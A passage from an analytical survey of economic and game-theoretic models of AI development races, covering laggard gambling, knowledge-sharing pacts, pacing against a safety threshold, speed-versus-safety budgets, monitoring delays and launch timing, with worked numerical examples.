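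This argument is about advances that make a specific dangerous technology look usable. It does not apply to research that reveals unknown dangers, because such research would make players more cautious.

### Why being behind makes risk attractive

Competitors who are behind also take risks in contests where no disaster is possible. In American football, a losing team with seconds left may throw a Hail Mary, a very long pass that will probably fail, because it will lose anyway if it plays normally. The same pass would be a bad idea for the team in front.

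*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models this idea as a research contest. Two players each pay a running cost c to stay in, and either can quit for good. Each can progress steadily at one unit a year or take a risky path on which progress varies. Whoever is ahead wins the prize P at a rate of λ.

If the laggard chose the steady path, the leader could do the same. The gap would never close, and the laggard would be investing in a race it was going to lose. So a laggard that stays in the race always takes the risky path, even if that path is slower on average. It quits once it is too far behind to catch up even with good luck.

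If the risky path is as fast on average as the steady one, the gap k* at which the laggard quits satisfies

cosh(2y) = (λP/c) · cosh(y), where y = k*√(2(r + λ))/s

Here r is the discount rate, s is the standard deviation of a year's progress on the risky path, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Suppose the leader wins at a rate of 0.5 a year, r is 0.1, staying in the race costs 1 a year, and s equals a normal year's progress. The laggard then keeps gambling until it is about 1.1 years behind if the prize is 6, or about 1.7 years behind if the prize is 12. Halving s halves these distances. As s approaches zero, even a tiny lead makes the laggard quit, which is the ε-preemption that Fudenberg and colleagues described in 1983.

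The leader usually takes the safe path. But if the risky path is somewhat faster on average, the leader also takes it when the laggard is close to quitting. This is because a lucky result would make the laggard quit, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader comfortably ahead.

A laggard can gamble without spending more. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that have fixed research budgets and choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together, and the gap stays the same. The laggard therefore wants to choose a different line from the leader, while the leader wants to copy the laggard. Cabral compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat copies the other's moves.

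When one line of research is slightly more promising, the laggard chooses it less often than the leader. It accepts a lower chance of success in return for results that are uncorrelated with the leader's. On average the laggard falls further behind, but it keeps a chance of catching up. If one line is much better, both firms choose it. Cabral proves the result for large enough leads, or for all leads under extra assumptions about how much the firms value the future.

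A firm that is far ahead already earns nearly as much as it can, so it would lose more from a step back than it would gain from a step forward. The reverse is true for a firm that is far behind. A gamble that leaves the expected gap unchanged therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff and raises the laggard's.

Other models have similar results. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that a laggard is more likely to choose the riskier path even though the leader invests more, so a laggard's low investment doesn't guarantee that it will be cautious.

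But close rivals may take risks too. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004) let players choose how unpredictably the gap between them moves, but not its average direction. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both also take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

All these models support the claim that laggards like uncertainty, but none of them includes a disaster that would also harm the laggard. A state that deploys a technology it does not understand might lose much more than the race, unlike a football team that throws a Hail Mary, which loses nothing if the pass fails. This is why the model of Stafford and colleagues requires high enmity as well as a gap. There is some behavioural evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI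 Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

If a capable laggard is dangerous because it fears losing, one remedy is to make losing less harmful to it. Stafford and Trager propose a pact that does this by letting the laggard benefit from the leader's discoveries.

In the model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings a benefit in every later period. The states split this benefit if both have made the discovery, and the leader keeps all of it if only the leader has. When the leader makes a new discovery, it may also turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later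 period, and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first but receives a steady supply of knowledge. The leader loses its monopoly on older discoveries, but it is certain to win and there are fewer accidents.

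Both sides must prefer this to a race, and the gap affects them in opposite ways. In one of the paper's examples, each state that does research has a 40 percent chance of making a discovery in each period, and one new discovery in ten is transformative. The second column below follows from those two figures.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning if both race | Laggard accepts the pact | Leader accepts the pact |
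|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | no | yes |
| 2 | 24% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 17% | yes | no |

The leader and the laggard both accept the deal only when the gap is 2, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The laggard refuses at a gap of 1 because its chance of winning is too good to give up, and the leader refuses at a gap of 3 because it is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

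High stakes make the pact possible because they give the leader enough to fear from a race. In this example, losing the race means a loss of 4 per period. If that loss is cut to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader refuses it at every gap.

The Goldilocks effect also requires the benefits of ordinary discoveries to be in a middle range. If the benefits are small, a race can be avoided whenever the gap is large enough, because a distant laggard either quits or accepts a deal that the leader is willing to keep. If they are too large, a race can't be avoided at any gap, because the laggard would do research even with no hope of winning, and the leader would not share.

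A deal between the two sides can sometimes hold even if they cannot check on each other. A laggard could do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, but it would have to pay for that research, and an accident would expose it. If transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating may not be worthwhile. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. This deal can still collapse if the leader is unlucky and goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share.

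The main precedent offered for the argument, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, fits it fairly well. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. From 1967 the superpowers revised the draft, and the final text promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The states close to building a bomb had enough leverage to demand something in return, but most states without one were far enough from building it to accept the deal.

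The evidence on whether the bargain itself prevented proliferation is mixed. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made states less likely to do so. Alliances also protected many states. The superpowers already had the bomb, so they were not asking anyone to give up a still undecided race.

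The two papers are also in tension because the pact works only if the laggard could rejoin the race, while Stafford and colleagues consider a capable laggard with high enmity the most dangerous player. The laggard has a reason to stay out while the pact holds. If the pact collapses, the leader faces a rival that is still behind but knows much more than it would have without help.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, once a laggard is ready to gamble, outsiders could reduce the danger by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are cautious about using the model to decide whom to help, and they think it may be better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy the technology. They also warn about the effects of leaks and cyber-espionage. A leak that brings hostile rivals level should make them more careful, but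 one that turns a hopeless laggard into a capable one could greatly increase the risk.

### Deployment without effort

Players in *Safety Not Guaranteed* learn for free and at a fixed average rate, so the model can predict when a player will deploy but not how much it will invest, as Stafford and colleagues acknowledge. If players could choose their effort, a discouraged laggard might almost stop working, as in Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war model, and never learn enough to build something worth the risk of deploying.

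Letting players choose their effort could also give them a new reason to gamble. If staying in the race became expensive enough, a state might deploy early just to end it. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because they struggled to find a historical case in which research alone became unaffordable. Building and maintaining weapons has been a much heavier burden.

Stafford and Trager include a cost of research in their model, but a state can only choose whether to do research, not how much. They leave how investment changes with the gap to future work and cite the 2019 model of Bimpikis and colleagues as a starting point. If a race could end because the laggard gave up, Stafford and colleagues would expect both effort and corner-cutting to peak around the gap where the laggard was about to give up, as in Hörner's endless race.

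## The view that shared danger can make a leader stop

A disaster that would ruin every firm gives each of them a selfish reason to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when that reason is strong enough to slow rivals down without a government forcing them to. In their model, the leader is most willing to wait when its rival is right behind it, which is close to the opposite of the case for a large lead.

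### A race against a moving threshold

The two firms' speeds run from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed), and the safety threshold, below which there is no risk, rises at a constant rate g, which is less than 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can occur at a hazard λ, which may rise with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, with capabilities Aᵢ and Aⱼ, firm i earns

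profitᵢ = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

so a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

When a pause begins, the danger continues until the threshold reaches the level of the systems that firms have already built, because those systems stay in use.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. One is to race at top speed from every position. The other, pacing, depends on where a firm stands:

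- A laggard races until it catches up.
- A leader below the threshold races up to it. A leader above it may run on to a chosen distance and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety arrives first, the leader moves along the threshold at speed g while the laggard closes the gap.
- Level firms race when they are below the threshold, move at speed g when they are on it, and pause when they are a little above it. If they are too far above it, they race.

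The laggard adds no danger by racing as long as it stays behind. A leader already above the threshold may still delay pausing if the hazard starts low and rises gradually, since a little more capability then adds little risk. If the hazard is constant, the leader either pauses immediately or never pauses.

### When pacing pays, and when firms will do it

Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.1, the discount rate r is 0.3 and g is 0.5, with time in years. Let the hazard above the threshold be constant, and let the firms start level on the threshold. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β), or 0.1 a year, and its future is worth

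1/(r − g(α − β)) = 5

times its current annual profit. If both race, profit grows twice as fast, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ)

Racing is therefore worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05, 5 at 0.1 and 3.3 at 0.2. Both firms do better by pacing once the hazard is above 0.1, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year.

This only compares two outcomes. Whether either is an equilibrium depends on what a firm could gain by changing its own behaviour. Slowing from top speed to speed g costs a firm (1 − g)α in growth, or 0.15 a year. If its rival slows too, the firm is spared (1 − g)β of damage from the rival's progress, and the net cost is only 0.10. A hazard of 0.12 is thus high enough to make slowing down together worthwhile, but too low to make it worthwhile alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the conditions for a Markov perfect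 equilibrium follow the same pattern:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps level firms on the threshold permanently.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing from every position is not.

When the hazard rises with distance, the same conditions apply to the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising one.

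In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. For example, suppose the hazard is 0.12 and a leader on the threshold is six months ahead. If the leader slows to speed g, its rival needs a year to draw level. Racing on is worth 4.55 times the leader's annual profit. Slowing down is worth 4.78 times that profit if the rival will then pace as well, but only 4.42 times if the rival will keep racing. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to pace too.

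Firms that remember the past could threaten to race forever if anyone breaks the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find that, where racing is a credible punishment, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so it does not extend the range of hazards at which pacing is possible. If r + λ is below α, firms with memory can also take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both get a higher payoff from this than from pacing, so firms that cooperate may choose it even though it exposes them to disaster.

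The firms in this model also count a disaster only as lost profit. In the example, level firms race at any hazard below 0.1, though most of the people exposed to a hazard just below that level would presumably find it far too high. A partial improvement in safety can also raise the risk of a disaster, much as it can in the model of Stafford and colleagues. At a hazard of 0.2, firms on the threshold can pace with no risk. If researchers cut the hazard to 0.08, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and if the firms race instead, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 55 percent.

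Speeding up the threshold has a better effect, because firms then give up less by staying on it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the other from 0.15 to 0.06.

### A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait

The table shows the longest time that a leader already past the threshold will wait for safety to catch up in the example, if both firms follow the pacing strategy. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, the leader races forever. The gap is the time the laggard would need, at top speed, to reach the leader's current capability.

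| Gap | Longest wait, hazard 0.12 | Longest wait, hazard 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 months | 19.5 months |
| 1 year | 0.7 months | 14.5 months |
| 2 years | will not wait | 11.2 months |
| Very large | will not wait | 6.7 months |

At a hazard of 0.12, a leader that is two years ahead does not even slow down when it reaches the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that widening the gap can turn a pausing leader into a racing one, but never the reverse.

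The leader's reward for waiting is the rival's later restraint, but the rival starts to hold back only once it has caught up. The leader is therefore more willing to wait when the gap is small and the rival will catch up soon. When the gap is large, the rival's racing reduces the leader's profits for years before the leader gets anything in return. The rival also has a reason to hurry, because falling further behind would make the leader less willing to wait.

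The case for a large lead assumes that only finishing first matters, so the leader can spend the rest of its lead on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, and the leader earns money every month it is ahead, so waiting always costs it some income. Their assumption seems closer to the position of a company selling AI models, while the finish-first assumption suits a state that mainly fears being beaten.

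The model also reverses the usual prediction, found in Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war, that firms work hardest when they are level. In this model, two level firms on the threshold may both be moving at half speed, but only if they expect each other to pace. If they expect a race, both run at top speed whatever the gap is.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing relies on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, so the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model matters. During this lag, of length L, a new capability is invisible to the rival, earns nothing, and poses no danger.

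A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can now run at top speed for the lag L before its rival responds. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms race at the same speed afterwards. In the example, pacing is sustainable with a lag of up to 6 months at a hazard of 0.105, 13 months at 0.11 and 29 months at 0.12. At 0.15 and above, it is sustainable with any lag, since a firm would not want to run past the threshold even if its rival never reacted. Below 0.1, it is not sustainable, however short the lag. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

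Firms could therefore gain from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as the AI research organisation METR, assess systems from inside the companies. Their assumption that undeployed systems are harmless is doubtful. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If those systems can cause a disaster, a secret sprint is dangerous before anyone outside the company knows about it.

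*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each decide, between one review date and the next, whether to pause or to advance in secret. Both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Neither can respond later by punishing a secret advance, so fear of a future race does not deter either government. Only monitoring good enough to catch an advance in time can deter them, and what each will pay for that monitoring is limited by what it gains from cooperation.

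### Who stops first

In Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, firms advance at full speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard has risen to the percentage rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it continued alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and, now on its own, will also prefer to stop. The race can end earlier if one firm stops first and accepts a permanent gap. Its rival then has less to gain from continuing and also stops before that point.

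The hazard level by which firms stop is higher when small leads matter more. In one of the paper's examples, firms divide the market according to the logistic contest function, whose sensitivity γ corresponds to decisiveness. A firm's profit at a tie grows at b + γ/2, where b is its growth without rivalry over shares. If b is 0.3, tied firms stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.3 when γ is zero, but they may go on until it reaches 0.8 when γ is 1. The same steepness at a tie that makes rivals spend most or cut safety most therefore also makes them stop later.

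Slow news undermines this restraint. Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the risk its rival creates. With a constant hazard above α and the profit formula from the pacing model, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay reaches

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With the earlier values of α, β and r and a hazard of 0.4, that is about 27 months. When the average delay is shorter than this, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they may go past the limit while each waits for the other. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. The formula implies that firms can tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous.

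Faster news about a rival's actions is less clearly helpful if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Such firms can cooperate in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope the other follows, in which case fast news helps because a willing rival follows sooner. Or both can stop on an agreed date, in which case fast news hurts because a firm loses little by racing on until it has confirmed that the other stopped.

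In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The outcome depends on how the average monitoring delay compares with the time the firms could expect to race before a disaster. If the delay is two and a half times as long, both firms can stop together in equilibrium. If it is equally long, that equilibrium no longer exists, and all the others end in disaster. If it is half as long, stopping first becomes worth the risk, so restraint is possible again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even though a large one would help, at least between rivals with little trust in each other.

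### How much rests on the assumptions

The pacing result depends heavily on the assumption that the safety threshold rises whatever the firms do, because a pause is useful only by giving safety time to catch up. If safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems, or if the firms themselves pay for the research, a pause could also slow the threshold's rise.

Fudenberg and Koh examine an extreme version in *Racing to Ruin*, where the danger from existing systems never goes away. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further, and firms stop when the growth rate of profit falls to

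λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is how fast the hazard rises as the technology advances. A hazard that is high but flat stops nobody. Suppose r is 0.3 and the hazard rises by 0.05 a year. At a hazard of 0.1, continuing costs a firm 12.5 percent of its future value per year, and at a hazard of 0.7 it costs only 5 percent. A firm whose profit would grow by 10 percent a year stops in the safer world and carries on in the more dangerous one, where it has less left to lose. In this version, shared danger prolongs the race.

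Models in which safety depends on the firms' choices are also less encouraging. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Each firm chooses only once, so none can slow down to get its rivals to follow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also hold back, less cooperatively, to learn from their rivals' experiments. If safety knowledge comes from such experiments, it will not accumulate while everyone waits.

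If fast development were expensive instead of free, a pause would save money, which should make pacing easier. But a laggard that had to pay for its progress might give up, as laggards do in many models of costly races. With no rival to wait for, the leader could then become less careful. In the example, a firm with no active rival races at any hazard below 0.15, while two level firms that expect restraint from each other can pace at any hazard of 0.10 or above.

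The restriction to two firms is harder to assess. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges the same limitation in its model, since private companies and smaller states may also be in the real race. If firms immediately see each other stop, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of them, because each knows that the others will see it stop and that the last one left will want to stop too. No such proof exists for pacing with more than two firms. A leader that pauses for one rival may be overtaken by a third firm that does not intend to pace itself, and with more firms there are more internal projects to monitor.

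The danger may also depend on firms other than the leader. If a second firm near the frontier adds to the hazard, a firm that stops makes the race safer for those still in it. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that stopping could therefore encourage the others to race for longer.

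## Whether more spending on the race means less safety

Some of the models above predict how hard rivals work, and others predict how careful they are. The views first disagree about whether working harder means taking less care. If it always did, a race would be least safe where rivals work hardest, and the views would mostly agree. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become reckless at a tie without working any harder, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a laggard can run at top speed without adding any danger. In models where developers divide resources between speed and safety, extra effort lowers safety only under certain conditions.

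### When cheaper computing power makes a race safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens to safety when the price of computing power changes. Each player in their model decides how much computing power to buy. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and an amount Xₛ to improve safety:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

The safety level s is the odds that the player does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of safety. A and B are the player's productivity at the two kinds of research, and α and β set how quickly each produces results. The number θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

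If a player multiplies both kinds of research by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More spending therefore makes it safer if α is greater than θβ, and less safe if α is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the player starts with an 80 percent chance of safety. Doubling both budgets, which keeps the split between safety and speed the same, raises the chance to 83 percent if θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 74 percent if θ is 2.

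The same condition applies when the two rivals are identical. Cheaper computing power makes their race safer when α is greater than θβ and more dangerous when α is smaller. Jensen and colleagues could not prove this, so they solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and found no exceptions.

Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, but a chatbot's harmless answers are weak evidence about controlling a far more capable system. θ can even be negative if only safe products perform well in the market. Few people would buy a capable but unsafe self-driving car, for example. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a similar incentive among companies that build products on someone else's AI model. These companies bear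 some of the costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety.

Subsidies for computing power also change the gap between the players. When θ is low, both players are willing to spend on safety, but subsidising the more productive one pushes its rival to cut corners on safety. If either player can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive one. When θ is high, bringing the players level makes both sacrifice safety to compete, so it is better to subsidise the more productive player. When θ is very high, subsidising neither is best.

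A large enough subsidy to one player makes disaster very unlikely, because its rival can no longer compete and the favoured player has cheap computing power to spare for safety. But smaller subsidies can lower safety, so a government that stopped before the subsidy was large enough might do more harm than good. The result also requires that the favoured player wants performance only in order to win. Otherwise, it might keep spending on performance instead of safety.

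Subsidising the more careful player can also make the race more dangerous. If that player thinks safety is only somewhat harder to achieve than its rival does, the rival may reduce its safety efforts to keep up. Helping the careful player is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and the loser of the race cannot cause a disaster.

### Dividing a fixed pool among more firms

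In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Dividing the industry's resources among more firms in this model leads each firm to put a larger share of its budget into speed, which makes the industry as a whole faster and AGI more likely to end in disaster.

A simple example, which is not from their paper, shows why. Suppose each firm devotes a share y of its resources to speed, and that if it wins, the probability of disaster is also y. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −1 to every firm. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take two years on average, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. With n equal firms, the equilibrium share solves

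(3n − 1)y² − (n − 1 − 4ρ)y − ρ = 0

where ρ is the discount rate divided by one firm's resources, or 0.1n here.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

A firm with no rivals hurries only because it is impatient. If it has rivals, slowing down also makes them more likely to win, and this matters more as the number of rivals grows.

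Extra resources make the race safer with one or two firms and more dangerous with five or ten. With two firms, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, so both want it soon. Ten times the resources would bring AGI much sooner, so the firms would have less reason to hurry and would spend a larger share on safety. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.13 on average when AGI arrives, so they prefer delay. But when every firm has more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does. A firm that holds back then delays AGI by less, so each firm shifts spending from safety to speed.

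Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same switch in their model. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk changes sign at the critical market size above which firms race for something with a negative expected value. In the five-firm example, a firm still races because its own win is worth 0.45 to it and a rival's win −0.27. Dziuda, a co-author, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

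Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors while also supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. The paper also suggests a role for a public project that puts safety first, and suggests that if a firm could credibly commit to slower development, its rivals would slow down too.

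In the example, risk depends only on how a firm divides its budget. This is the borderline case in Jensen and colleagues' model, where α equals θβ and scaling up both kinds of research leaves safety unchanged. If safety research benefited more from scale, extra resources could make even a crowded race safer.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

In Gan's model, racing is harmful because it leaves less time for safety research. Three labs either race or follow a common rule, under which each devotes the same share of its computing power to capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The labs take 18 months to get through the dangerous period when they race and 69 months under the rule.

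These numbers depend on assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses the same example and warns that its numbers "are not estimates". Gan also chose the decisiveness of the race to make the model produce the 18 months, so this figure is not a prediction. The model shows how much slower the labs would go under other incentives if the assumptions held.

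The comparison depends on how much one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard, which Gan calls the value of a month, V. At racing speed, an extra month of safety research removes hazard worth 10.8 percent a month, while longer exposure to risky systems adds 2.6 percent. V is therefore about 8.3 percent a month, with the small discrepancy due to rounding.

Under a common rule, the labs slow down until V has fallen to their discount rate r. A lab that races alone bears only one Nth of the hazard it adds, where N is the number of labs. By arriving a month earlier, it gains r from getting its payoff sooner and m(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where m is decisiveness and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Racing labs therefore stop speeding up when

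V = Nr + m(N − 1)π

With r at 0.25 percent a month, m at 0.075 and π at one half, the right-hand side is 8.25 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points are ordinary impatience, 0.5 arise because each lab ignores the hazard it imposes on the other two, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. The table shows the effect of Gan's removing each of the last two components. The 37-month figure comes from the model's formula for arrival dates.

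| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab bears all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither the contest to get ahead nor the hazard that labs impose on each other could produce such a fast race alone. A lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so every private benefit of speed, including getting ahead, weighs three times as heavily in its decision. The share of the risk due to the contest therefore depends on which force is removed first. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk if removed first, 39 percent if removed second, and 65 percent on average. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, its average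 share falls to 44 percent, and the hazard that labs impose on each other becomes the larger cause.

The common rule amounts to almost stopping capability research while computing power keeps growing. A less drastic rule that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would leave a 47 percent risk. If one lab alone slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall only to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope that a credible commitment would draw a much stronger response from rivals.

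Spending more on safety can also make labs race faster. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. The risk would still fall, but only to 54 percent. Gan therefore doubts that safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, would slow the race.

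The labs in this model earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no revenue when they move computing power into research. If they did, they would probably race less hard. The model also assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power, unlike the fixed pool above. Even so, the risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four.

### If every lab published its findings at once

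If each lab in Gan's model published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without agreeing on speed. This is because no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its research adds.

This removes the contest term from the equation above and replaces Nr with r, so each lab stops where V equals r. If speed stopped affecting the prize but labs still kept their findings private, each lab would still ignore two thirds of the hazard it added.

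This result is compatible with Grossman and Shapiro's, in which a licence that brings two firms level makes both spend the most. Their licence covers only one intermediate result, so each firm can still pull ahead with its next discovery, and being level makes that discovery more valuable. In Gan's model, every later discovery is public too, so neither firm can pull ahead and both have less reason to spend.

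Delays, private research and foreign readers keep real releases from having this full effect. With Gan's numbers, a delay that gave the publishing lab a six-month head start would raise its odds of beating a rival by 57 percent.

The hazard in Gan's model is losing control of AI, so the model leaves out people who might misuse published findings. It also leaves out the encouragement effect, because its labs already know they can reach the goal. In Ding's model, publishing a safety warning can spur a rival. A reward for warnings reduces the risk of an accident only if the lab itself has little to lose from an accident, and even then the reward needs a cap.

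### Launching too early or too late

Competition can make AI less safe even if spending doesn't rise. Choi and colleagues model two firms that have already built their products. Each can launch now, or test first and launch in a second period if it finds no danger. If a firm launches now and its product proves unsafe, it can withdraw the product, but it is liable for some of the harm. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival launches later.

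Suppose a product has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A safe product earns 1 per period for a sole seller, and an unsafe one costs the firm 5 in liability. Launching now would therefore lose 0.2 on average. If tests reveal every danger and firms value both periods equally, the two firms together do best if they wait.

Now suppose the first to launch keeps 80 percent of the market, and the products are so similar that both are safe or neither is. Launching first wins an extra 30 percent of the market in the 80 percent of cases where both are safe, a gain of 0.24. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.2, so both firms launch untested products.

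If the first to launch keeps only 70 percent of the market, the gain is 0.16, and a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. But it will launch if it expects its rival to launch, because the two would then split the market and each lose only 0.1 in the first period. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fear of missing out. A rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. If the two products' risks were unrelated, both would be safe only 64 percent of the time, and even a firm that expected to keep 80 percent of the market could prefer to wait.

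When tests are poor and the products are similar, firms can launch too late rather than too early. Each waits for the other to launch and reveal whether the technology is safe, even though both would earn more by launching together.

A well-chosen liability rule can lead a single firm to launch at the socially best time and still not stop competing firms from rushing. If consumers gain C for every 1 that the firm earns and an unsafe product does harm D, the right liability for a single firm is D/(1 + C). With a harm of 25 and a consumer gain of 4, this gives the liability of 5 used in the example, where the competing firms still rush. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating risky launches directly. Their model does not cover a catastrophe that would ruin both firms, because in the model a firm with a safe product carries on after its rival has caused harm.

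### What a combined model would need

In the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan, effort cannot respond to a changing gap. Firms in the first model make their decisions once and for all, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. Each of Gan's labs chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot speed up when a rival draws level or slow down once it is comfortably ahead. Jensen and colleagues let unequal players choose both how much to spend and how to divide that spending, but their race lasts a single round.

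A model that combined these results with the tug-of-war would have players repeatedly choose how much to spend, and how to split it between speed and safety, as the gap between them changed. Effort would have to cost money, so that a player discouraged by falling behind could save some by quitting. Safety knowledge would have to accumulate from the players' own research, and a disaster would have to harm all of them.

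As of early December 2026, no published model appears to have combined these features. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest, but the firms in its model pay for neither speed nor safety, so they have no budget to divide.

Such a model could show how tied rivals fund their extra effort. If they spend new money, as Harris and Vickers assume, they could keep up their safety research, and the main harm would be the time they lost. If they take the money from safety research, a close race would be dangerous both because they lose time and because they do less of that research.

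## Whether people spend more when the race is close

We should check that evenly matched rivals make an extra effort before asking what they give up to make it. This is hard to check with real companies, because outsiders rarely know how much a company spent on a particular race or how far ahead it thought it was. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rules, pays participants according to their results, and sees both the gap and the spending in every round.

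Zizzo's 2002 test of Harris and Vickers' theory gave it little support. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Leaders spent no more than laggards who were close behind, and laggards did not leave the race to the leader as the gap widened. Level players invested more as they neared the finish, but so did players in general, a pattern Zizzo could not explain.

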